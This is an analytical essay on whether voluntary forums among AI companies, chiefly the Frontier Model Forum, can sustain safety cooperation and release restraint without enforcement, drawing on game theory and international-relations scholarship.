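# Whether voluntary forums among AI developers sustain cooperation and restraint without enforcement

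## The forums AI developers have set up and what is asked of them

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI models also share some information about dangers and make joint promises about safety. They do much of this through voluntary forums, which are standing bodies where competitors meet and agree on practices, but which have no power to punish a member. The main one in AI is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. People who study treaties, cartels and industry self-regulation have argued for decades about whether such bodies change what their members do.

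Suppose two frontier developers (companies training some of the most capable current models) each have a new model almost ready for release. Each would prefer that both spend another eight weeks testing for dangerous abilities rather than both release now. But a developer that waits while its rival releases may lose customers, investment and staff, and each fears being the only one to wait. The two meet at a forum and promise each other to wait the eight weeks, but nobody will fine a developer that breaks the promise.

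In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the signatories acknowledged no single lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

### The Frontier Model Forum

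The four founders announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the forum's *Publications*. It had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, submitted *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) as testimony to a US House subcommittee. Neither Elon Musk's company xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member.

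The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The forum focuses on large-scale harm, chiefly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. It counts any general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a developer some months behind the leader can still qualify.

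Members fund the forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the operating board that oversees the executive director. The forum does not lobby. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each of the six firms, most of them from policy or public affairs jobs, and reports operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in 2025. That is enough to pay for a small secretariat but not an inspectorate. In *Our purpose*, an early statement, the founders also promised an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds, but the forum's current summary of its governance mentions only the director and the operating board.

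The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* (2024) sets out what a company must show to join. It must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must take part in the forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years. The condition closest to the eight-week case is that a member have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A firm with such a review process meets this condition even if it has never delayed a deployment.

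These are all conditions of entry. The criteria and the governance summary mention no fines, inspections, or procedure for expelling a member that abandons its safety reviews after joining. Expulsion would probably do little harm to a company, since it could still train and sell models outside the forum, as xAI does.

The forum mostly produces documents. Between October 2023 and July 2026 it published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from measuring computing power to thresholds for biological risk. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum also manages what remains of the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative supported by the four founding firms and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second.

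The latest joint product is a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. Raters score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likened the scale to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. Executives from every member except Meta praise the scale in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, but the announcement does not oblige any member to use it.

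### Promises outside the forum

Developers also make promises to governments, as they did in 2023 and 2024, and again in November 2026 with the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that 10 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the call, but Google and Meta did not.

Companies also write their own safety policies. Every FMF member has published one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). In a typical policy, the company names severe risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if it has. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and allows work on a model that would substantially contribute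 to a catastrophe only with safeguards. Companies can change their own policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's assessment of AI companies, reviewers judged that these frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

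A planned standards body might go further than any of these. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, which can fine and expel its members. They had first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, and that its enforcement powers remained undefined. It would no longer be a voluntary forum if the companies gave it the power to fine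 them.

### Enforcement and restraint

Enforcement means a penalty that a court, a regulator or another third party imposes on a company for breaking a commitment. Arguments about forums go wrong when people don't distinguish enforcement from monitoring, retaliation and loss of reputation. Suppose one of the two developers releases its model after three weeks instead of eight. Monitoring is finding that out, whether through an outside evaluator, a leak or the dates in a published test report. The rival may then retaliate by cutting its own testing short or by no longer sharing what it knows about new attacks. The first developer may also lose reputation, as customers, recruits and officials come to trust it less. Enforcement would require somebody with authority over the company to fine it or block the release.

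*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies ways to govern AI models in use, also treats monitoring and enforcement as separate functions. A regime can have one without the other. Monitoring does not itself penalize a company, but retaliation, lost reputation and fines all depend on it, because nobody can respond to a breach they don't know about. The FMF asks applicants for evidence when they join, but its published criteria do not provide for checking on them afterwards.

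What the companies have promised also matters. A forum may help its members share things that benefit all of them, or it may get them to show restraint by giving up or delaying something that would bring a competitive advantage. If one company warns another about a new jailbreak, the second can repair its model and the first loses very little. Holding back a finished model for eight weeks could put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

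Sharing and restraint can overlap. A company that warns others its model has become good at hacking also reveals to rivals how far ahead it is, so some sharing does give up an advantage. Some delays give up nothing, because the model was not ready or the company would have tested it that long anyway. A delay is good evidence that a forum produces restraint if it put the company at a disadvantage and the company would not have made it without the others' promise. The briefs, the research grants and the jailbreak scale are nearly all sharing. They may be valuable, but they are weak evidence about what a member would do with the eight weeks.

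### Two games

Game theory offers an exact version of the developers' problem. Call testing for the full eight weeks "cooperating" and releasing early "defecting", and let points stand for how much a developer values each outcome, counting safety as well as money. In a prisoner's dilemma the points look like this:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cooperates | 3 (rival gets 3) | 0 (rival gets 5) |
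| Developer defects | 5 (rival gets 0) | 1 (rival gets 1) |

If the rival waits, the developer gets 5 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If the rival releases, the developer gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Releasing is better for the developer in both cases. The same is true for the rival, so both release and get 1 each. If both had waited, each would have got 3.

A promise doesn't change these numbers. A developer that completely believes its rival's promise still gets 3 points for waiting and 5 for not waiting. If a fine is certain to be imposed and is worth more than 2 points, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does. The fine has to be larger when monitoring is weaker, so if monitors catch only half of all breaches, it has to be worth more than 4 points.

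If releasing alone brings 2 points instead of 5, perhaps because the developer would take the blame for anything the extra testing would have caught, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all keep to their posts, while any one of them can run off after a hare. A developer that expects its rival to wait now prefers to wait too, since 3 beats 2, but one that expects its rival to release still prefers to release, since 1 beats 0. The only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the rival will do. Waiting is the better choice once a developer thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to wait, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma releasing is better however likely the rival is to wait.

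Whether a forum without enforcement powers can sustain cooperation depends on which game the developers are in. If it is a stag hunt, such a forum may be enough, because regular meetings and shared test results can give developers the confidence in each other that they lack. Meetings achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma played once unless something else changes the payoffs.

Axios called the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. The petition's remark about competitive pressure fits that reading, but it fits a stag hunt equally well, since a developer that waits alone gets 0 in both games. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing development was "in everyone's interest", which also fits both games, because in each one developers get 3 if they all wait and 1 if none do. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were certain that its rivals would wait. Public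 statements cannot settle this, because a company that plans to defect also gains from a reputation for good faith.

The answer probably depends on the request. Being first with a much better model can bring a company customers, and the model can speed up its next round of research. Both effects raise the reward for defecting alone towards 5. An accident that led to regulation of the whole industry would lower it. The same six firms could be in a stag hunt over how to rate jailbreaks and in a prisoner's dilemma over when to release their best models.

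Even in a stag hunt, cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. Suppose a developer benefits from waiting only if all six FMF members wait. If it thinks each of the other five is 90% likely to wait, independently, then the chance that all five will is 59%, which is just enough to make waiting the better choice. At 85% each, the chance falls to 44%, and the developer does better to release. Competitors outside the forum lower the chance further.

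Scholars have given four main answers to whether a forum without penalties can get its members to hold back. Neoliberal institutionalists, who study how self-interested states cooperate without a world government, hold that repeated dealings and shared information are enough, because a member that defects loses its rivals' future cooperation. Sceptics reply that without penalties, members agree to little more than they would have done anyway. Theorists of socialisation expect regular contact to change members' aims and habits, so that holding back comes to seem normal or even desirable. Scholars of industry self-regulation argue that forums restrain their members only when an outside authority is ready to act if the forums fail.

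## The view that repeated dealings and shared information are enough

The political scientist Robert Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, asked how governments could keep cooperating on trade, money and oil as the United States lost the dominance that had helped sustain that cooperation. He accepted the assumptions of realism, the school that expects conflict among states because no government stands above them. In his model governments are selfish and calculating, and nobody can force them to keep a promise. He concluded that they can still cooperate if they expect to keep dealing with each other and can see what the others do, and that institutions help with both.

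Keohane distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each party's selfish policy already suits the others, whereas cooperation requires at least one party to change what it would otherwise have done.

Keohane wrote about bodies such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, but he took much of his reasoning from economists who study firms. He compared international arrangements to the "quasi-agreements" of a few large competitors, which no court will uphold but which still shape how the firms behave. His theory can therefore reasonably be applied to six AI companies. However, cooperation may be harder for them than for states, because states rarely disappear, whereas an AI company can go bankrupt or be bought. A company that doubts it will exist in five years has less to lose by cheating.

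### What an institution adds

An institution can lead its members to give future dealings more weight in today's decisions. Keohane and Robert Axelrod, who had run computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, called this weight the shadow of the future in their 1985 article "Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy". They thought it grew when players expected to deal with each other for a long time, when the stakes stayed similar from round to round, and when reliable news of a breach arrived quickly. A forum with regular meetings may help members expect long dealings and learn of breaches quickly. It can do little about the stakes, which may jump if one model turns out far better than the last.

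Keohane thought information mattered most. He borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which buyers of used cars cannot tell good ones from bad, so they offer a low price for all of them and the owners of good cars refuse to sell. In the same way, a government that cannot prove it will keep a promise may lose an agreement that would have helped everyone. Keohane thought open governments had an advantage because outsiders could judge how serious they were. An AI developer that lets outsiders watch its testing gains the same advantage, but at some risk of exposing its secrets.

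Institutions also make bargaining easier. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties a laundry's washing. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 on drying indoors. The economist Ronald Coase argued that the two would strike a deal even if the factory had every right to pollute, because the laundry could offer it, say, $15,000 to stop. But he assumed clear legal rights, perfect information and free bargaining. Keohane pointed out that world politics lacks all three, and he saw institutions as partial substitutes. Once governments have agreed on rules and a place to meet, each further agreement is easier to reach. He also expected institutions to be easier to maintain than to create.

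When issues are linked, a party that breaks an agreement on one can lose on others. In one of Keohane's examples, a government wants to restrict imports of nuts and bolts but also wants foreign markets to stay open to its semiconductors. If its partners treat the restriction as a violation of GATT, it may lose more on semiconductors than it gains on nuts and bolts. Similarly, if an AI developer released its model after three weeks, its rivals might stop warning it about new jailbreaks.

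Finally, published rules tie a developer's reputation to a clear standard. Rivals can see that a developer promised eight weeks of testing and did three, whereas without a stated standard they could argue endlessly about whether three weeks was careless. Keohane trusted reputation more than the fear of setting a bad precedent, because everyone shares the harm from a bad precedent, while the offender alone bears the harm from a bad reputation.

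### How much the future has to matter

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two developers get 3 points each if both wait and 1 each if both release early. If only one releases early, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the repeated version, they play again with every new model, with no known last round. Each developer waits until the other releases early, then releases early in every later round, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

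Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a developer values the next round relative to this one. If both keep waiting, each gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A developer that breaks the promise gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A developer that values the next round at least half as much as this one has no reason to break the promise first.

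This assumes that the rival notices the breach in time to respond in the next round. Suppose instead that the cheating developer collects 5 points in each of k rounds before the rival responds. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, so δ must be at least 0.5^(1/k). The last column below shows what breaking the promise is worth to a developer with a discount factor of 0.8, for whom keeping it is worth 15.

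| Rounds of cheating before the rival responds | Lowest discount factor that sustains waiting | Value of cheating when δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16.8 |

A forum that cuts detection from four rounds to two lowers the discount factor required for cooperation from 0.84 to 0.71. A developer with a discount factor of 0.8 would then keep its word, where under slower detection it would cheat. Faster detection makes no difference to a developer at 0.6, which cheats in both cases, or to one at 0.9, which cheats in neither. To deter cheating, the response has to arrive before discounting halves the value the developer places on future payoffs.

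How much a forum can speed up detection depends on what its members have promised. A release is public, so rivals learn of an early one within hours whether or not they belong to a forum. They may not learn for months that a developer ran superficial tests during its eight weeks, or that it was using the unreleased model to speed up its own research. In such cases, shared test results or outside evaluators could shorten k considerably, if members allowed them.

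The discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be no next round worth playing. Suppose a developer would value the next round at 0.95 if it were certain to come, but sees a one-in-three chance that the current race will decide the whole contest. Its discount factor falls to about 0.63. At that level it will keep its promise only if its rival responds after a single round, and below 0.5 no forum can help.

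The developer waits only because its rival would otherwise release early in every later round, and the developer would lose 2 points each time. This is retaliation rather than enforcement, since no court or regulator imposes the loss. Keohane explicitly recognized the role of such threats, citing studies of crises and experimental games in which threats and punishments combined with promises and rewards worked better than persuasion and good example alone.

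The penalty is awkward for AI safety because the rival punishes a hasty release with hasty releases of its own, and the public bears part of the harm. After a breach, both developers would also do better to forgive and resume cooperating, since each would get 3 points a round instead of 1. A developer that expects to be forgiven has less reason to keep its word.

### Aiming retaliation among six firms

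With two developers, retaliation falls only on the one that broke its promise. In a group of six, if one member releases early and another responds by cutting its own testing short, the response hurts the four members that kept their promises as well as the offender. Those four may not know whether they are seeing a punishment or a second breach. Axelrod and Keohane called this the sanctioning problem. Members have to identify the offender, punish it alone, and have enough reason to punish despite what they lose by doing so.

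Each member may also prefer to leave punishment to the others. Keohane expected weak retaliation wherever a violation harmed many parties slightly and none severely. By the time he wrote, governments had used GATT's provisions for retaliation only once, and ineffectively.

If only one or two of the five other members retaliate, and the offender's later payoff falls to 2 instead of 1, the discount factor it needs to keep its promise rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 0.67. If the payoff falls only to 2.5, the required discount factor is 0.8. If the response is so mild that the offender still gets 3, it will break the promise however much it cares about the future.

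A forum can penalize an offender more precisely by withholding a benefit that only members receive. Keohane observed that international bodies often work this way. Only members of the International Energy Agency, a group of oil-consuming countries, could draw on its scheme for sharing oil in an emergency. If a member of the Frontier Model Forum broke a promise, the forum could in principle stop sending it warnings about jailbreaks and other threats. But that would leave a widely used model open to attack, so the other members might be reluctant to do it. The benefit would also have to be worth more to the offender than being first with a new model, which seems doubtful for most of what the forum shares.

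### The evidence from treaties

Governments often keep promises that no court can enforce, but they may be promising only what they already meant to do. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, conceded that it is hard to separate an institution's effect from the effect of the interests that led states to create it. They were answering John Mearsheimer, a realist who had argued that institutions have no independent effect on what states do. They claimed only that institutions sometimes matter, and they cited several studies that tried to show when.

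One study, by Ronald Mitchell, examined treaties on oil pollution at sea and found that compliance depended on the type of rule. Rules about which tanks ships could use greatly reduced deliberate oil dumping. This result fits the theory's emphasis on visible conduct, because how a ship is built is much easier to check than what its crew does in mid-ocean. However, port authorities can detain a ship that lacks the right equipment, and no AI forum has a comparable power over a model.

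Lisa Martin's own research on economic sanctions comes closer to restraint, because a country that imposes sanctions gives up trade that others could take. She found much more cooperation when international organizations were involved. During the Falklands War of 1982, members of the European Community joined Britain's sanctions against Argentina, and the Community provided a link between the sanctions and the dispute over budget contributions. Linking the two issues produced a costly concession. Britain could bargain over Community money, but the Frontier Model Forum, with revenue of $3 million in 2025, has very little to offer a company that might lose billions by waiting.

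Keohane and Martin also asked why states would spend money and prestige on institutions that made no difference. This argument is weak for AI forums, because the companies have spent so little on them. Keohane and Martin suggested that a sceptic might explain such institutions as a way to "pacify inattentive publics", and a company facing public alarm about AI could find that worth $3 million.

### From states to AI developers

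Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead companies to spend less on safety than the companies themselves would like. They treated this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting.

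Let p be the chance, in a developer's view, that its rival will cooperate. Call its payoff *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. It should cooperate when

p × *a* + (1 − p) × *b* > p × *c* + (1 − p) × *d*.

Askell and her co-authors derived from this condition five factors that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a better outcome when all cooperate, a smaller loss for a firm that cooperates while others defect, a smaller gain for a firm that defects while others cooperate, and a worse outcome when all defect. They expected close competition between the leading firms to make cooperation less likely, because it raises the gain from defecting while others cooperate.

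No amount of trust satisfies the condition in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, but repetition changes that. With a discount factor of 0.8 and rivals that respond after one round, the totals over all rounds are as follows.

| | Rival waits until betrayed | Rival always releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits until betrayed | 15 | 4 |
| Developer always releases early | 9 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt. A developer should now wait if it thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that its rival will also wait. At a discount factor of 0.6, that chance must be more than 50%. Regular meetings might well create these modest levels of trust. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because always releasing early is also stable. A developer that expects its rival to release early does better by doing the same.

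Askell and colleagues recognized that their model was too simple, since a company might neglect safety without meaning to, and its rivals might be unable to tell whether it was keeping an agreement. Such doubts are dangerous under a grim trigger. If there is a 5% chance in each round that somebody wrongly concludes that a company didn't wait, cooperation is more likely than not to have collapsed within 14 rounds. Cooperation would survive such mistakes under a more forgiving response, but some real breaches would go unpunished. A forum can help by defining the promise precisely, for example by listing the tests that count towards the eight weeks.

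They also saw that rapid AI progress could undermine this approach, writing in a note that responsible development may then be closer to a one-off game than a repeated one. This was hypothetical in 2019, but by late 2026 the heads of leading companies were treating it as a practical concern, which suggests a lower discount factor than the theory's supporters would like.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a different way for companies to benefit from good conduct. In this "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure then pushes others to adopt it. Recruits choose the more careful company, and customers and the media sometimes reward it too, so rivals copy the practice to avoid losing out.

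Suppose that in the single-round game, a developer that releases early loses recruits and customers worth more than 2 points to a rival that waits. This loss has the same effect as a fine of more than 2 points, so the dilemma disappears without anyone retaliating and without a forum. If the loss is less than 2 points, a developer that expects its rival to wait still gains by releasing early.

So the size of the reward matters, and Amodei's evidence of its size is mostly an anecdote. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, or say how many companies copied a practice after showing interest. As Anthropic's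 head, he is well placed to see what his recruits do, but he also has a stake in the conclusion.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, likes the mechanism and thinks its effects are usually good. But he points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them. The sample is also skewed, since it includes only people who accepted Anthropic's offer, not those who went elsewhere because of the same practice.

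Amodei made a broader claim at a Council on Foreign Relations event, where he called the years since he left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company. He cited Anthropic's early investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, as one example of its commitment. That is evidence of what Anthropic did, but to establish a race to the top, he would also need to show that other companies invested more in the field because Anthropic had, rather than because their own models were growing more capable.

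Evidence about customers is even weaker. Fortune found irony in Anthropic's commercial success, because its founders had left OpenAI partly over what they saw as too much emphasis on commercial products. That success would fit Amodei's account if customers were paying for caution, but they may simply like the models. Askell and her co-authors doubted that buyers could judge the safety of a complex AI system, in which case they could not reward it. A forum could help by publishing comparable safety results for each member, although a member that expected to come out badly would have good reason to object.

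The mechanism probably works best for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a safety method or a risk report. Delaying a strong model is harder, because customers who want the best model now may leave during the delay. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, it has sometimes shown restraint, but that doesn't establish that it benefited commercially or that rivals followed.

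Amodei also acknowledges that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence. In repeated-game terms, the second race leaves less time for the future dealings that cooperation depends on. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founding strategy included arguing for public safeguards as well as putting market pressure on rivals, and in the same essay he calls for legislation on testing, outside evaluators and the pace of development.

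## The view that promises without penalties stay shallow

Many sceptics accept that governments keep most of their treaties, including those with no court behind them, but think this is because governments promise very little. If a forum asked its members for something costly, these sceptics would expect the members to refuse, or to agree and then cheat. Keohane argued that members can deter cheating when they deal with each other often and can see what the others do. His critics reply that rivals also care about who gains more, and that the temptation to cheat grows with the size of the promise. AI developers may also believe that one of the next few rounds will decide the whole contest, which is a further reason for doubt.

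### Caring about who gets more

In the games described so far, a developer with 3 points is equally content whether its rival has 3 points or 30. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that states have to watch relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival, because no government protects them. He expected a state to turn down an agreement that would make it much richer if its partner would become richer still.

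Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, agreed with Keohane that cheating is a serious obstacle to cooperation. But he argued, against Keohane, that even states that could not cheat each other would worry about the gap between their gains, because a richer state can build a stronger army. A similar worry could cause an eight-week pause to fail even if everybody could monitor it perfectly. The leading developer may fear that its rivals will use the time to catch up, while the rivals may fear that the pause will lock in their disadvantage.

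Grieco proposed a formula for this attitude, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, later examined. A state takes its own payoff and subtracts its rival's lead, multiplied by a number for how much it minds the lead. Call that number w. When both developers wait, or both release early, neither leads, so they still get 3 each or 1 each. A developer that releases alone now values the result at 5 + 5w instead of 5, because it enjoys being ahead as well as having the points. If its rival responds in the next round and never forgives, keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when

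3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 5w + δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least (2 + 5w)/(4 + 5w).

The minimum discount factor at which a developer keeps its promise is 0.5 when w is 0, as in the earlier calculation. It rises to 0.69 at w = 0.5, 0.78 at w = 1 and 0.86 at w = 2. So a developer with a discount factor of 0.7 would keep its promise if it cared only about its own points, but would break it if a point of lead mattered to it as much as a point of its own. The points already include the customers and staff that a slow developer loses to a fast one, so w should cover only other reasons to care about a lead, such as the fear that it will keep growing in later rounds. Counting these losses again in w would make cooperation look harder than it is.

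Concern for relative gains can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer gets 2 points for releasing alone and 3 if both wait. If it also values each point of lead over its rival at w, releasing alone is worth 2 + 2w, which is more than 3 once w passes 0.5. At w = 0.25 the game is still a stag hunt, but the developer must be more than 75% sure that its rival will wait before it waits too, instead of 50%.

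Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains hinder cooperation between two competitors but matter much less when there are more than two. This is encouraging for sharing, because two companies that warn each other about jailbreaks both gain on everybody else, and neither needs to worry much about which of them gained more. The case for restraint is weaker, since two companies that delay their models lose ground to every company that doesn't. Axios reported that US labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China. A pause by the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would raise the same fear.

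Mearsheimer cited three studies in which concern about relative gains had affected dealings between allies. Stephen Krasner found that governments negotiating over international communications worried a great deal about who gained more and little about cheating. Grieco studied American and European efforts to carry out agreements on non-tariff trade barriers, and found that success depended mainly on how the gains were divided. Michael Mastanduno found the same concern in American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. These governments had little reason to fear attack from one another, so relative gains can evidently matter without a military threat. Keohane conceded in 1993 that he had made "a major mistake" by saying too little about how states divide the gains.

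None of this establishes how large w is for an AI company. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) used a simple game to reformulate the dispute, which earlier writers had treated as a disagreement about what states want. On Mearsheimer's reading, Powell thinks states can mostly ignore relative gains when aggression is too costly to be a real option. The equivalent question for AI companies is what a leader can do to the company behind it. w should be close to zero if a lead lasts only until the next release, but it could be large if the leader can use its model to speed up its own research and pull further ahead.

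Lieshout thought Grieco too pessimistic even on realist assumptions, because Grieco had left out what would happen without an agreement. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains more from it. A company that expected hasty releases to end in disaster might likewise accept a pause that favoured its rival. Lieshout also showed that Grieco's formula doesn't match his claim. Suppose an agreement would bring one state 25 units and its partner 60. The state should refuse according to Grieco's claim, but if the formula gives the gap in gains a weight of 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so it accepts.

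### How much a promise asks

A government that signs only treaties that suit it can have a perfect compliance record. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrated this with an imaginary school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district without cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, although her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

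Downs and colleagues were answering what they called the managerial school, a group of scholars who had found that governments comply with most agreements and that punishment plays little part in this. Downs and colleagues did not dispute the finding, but asked how deep the agreements were. They measured depth by how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. If most agreements are shallow, states gain almost nothing by breaking them, and their compliance does not show what they would do under a deeper one. The Frontier Model Forum's entry condition on safety reviews is shallow in this sense for any company that already ran such reviews.

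Their model has two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100% when they don't cooperate. Deeper cuts benefit both, but the reward for cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. At a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each country would answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Longer punishments can support deeper cuts, but even if both countries would respond to cheating by abandoning the treaty for good, they cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

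The same thing happens in the developers' game. Suppose a developer has a discount factor of 0.8, and its rival answers a breach by releasing early for a few rounds before forgiving it. If breaking the promise brings 5 points, two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter it. If the promised delay is longer, so that being alone on the market brings 8 points, deterrence takes five rounds. Above 11 points, no amount of retaliation is enough.

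Downs and colleagues use "enforcement" more broadly than it has been used here, to include retaliation by other members. They suspected that the most effective punishments might come from individual states acting without perfect coordination. They argued that deeper promises need stronger penalties, but not that a court must impose them.

The evidence for this view comes mostly from arms control, the environment and trade. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at its existing level. The second would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging gases that people credit to the Montreal Protocol came before governments ratified it. Trade rules, by contrast, have become much more demanding over time, and the penalties have grown with them. Either party to a dispute could block a ruling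 under GATT, whereas the World Trade Organization lets the winner retaliate unless every member, including the winner, objects.

This pattern fits their theory, but it would also appear if governments that had already decided to cooperate closely found penalties easy to accept. Exceptions include treaties at the end of the Cold War, which eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe and cut strategic warheads by about 40% without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have built without the treaties. They may be right, but replies like this make the theory harder to test, because a sceptic can often find a reason why an apparently deep agreement was shallow.

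They also conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for international cooperation than all efforts at punishment and dispute resolution combined. For AI, cheaper and faster testing might have a similar effect. If developers could run eight weeks of tests in one week, a promise to complete the tests before release would be much easier to keep, and a forum without penalties might sustain it.

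Members who want deeper cooperation could agree to harsher penalties. Downs and colleagues thought governments hold back because their leaders expect to want an exception one day. In a recession, for instance, an industry may offer a politician strong support in return for protection from imports. Leaders therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when they badly need to. A chief executive who can imagine having to release a model early has a similar reason to prefer a forum that cannot impose fines.

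One possible solution is to admit only members that will rarely need to cheat and let them set stricter rules. Downs and colleagues did not know whether governments have to choose between broad membership and deep commitments. But a small club of cautious AI developers would leave out the companies whose early releases its members fear most.

### Defiance or confusion

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the managerial case that Downs and colleagues attacked. They assumed that states generally try to keep their agreements, and called this an assumption because they saw no way to verify it. Nobody could say, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

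Chayes and Chayes gave several reasons why it is plausible to assume that states generally comply with treaties. Officials have too little time to keep weighing the advantages and disadvantages of each rule, so they usually follow it. Governments negotiate treaties at length, which brings the terms closer to their interests and sometimes changes how they see those interests. States also feel some obligation to obey the law, much as people do. Chayes and Chayes accepted that states sometimes break a treaty deliberately, but they thought this was rare.

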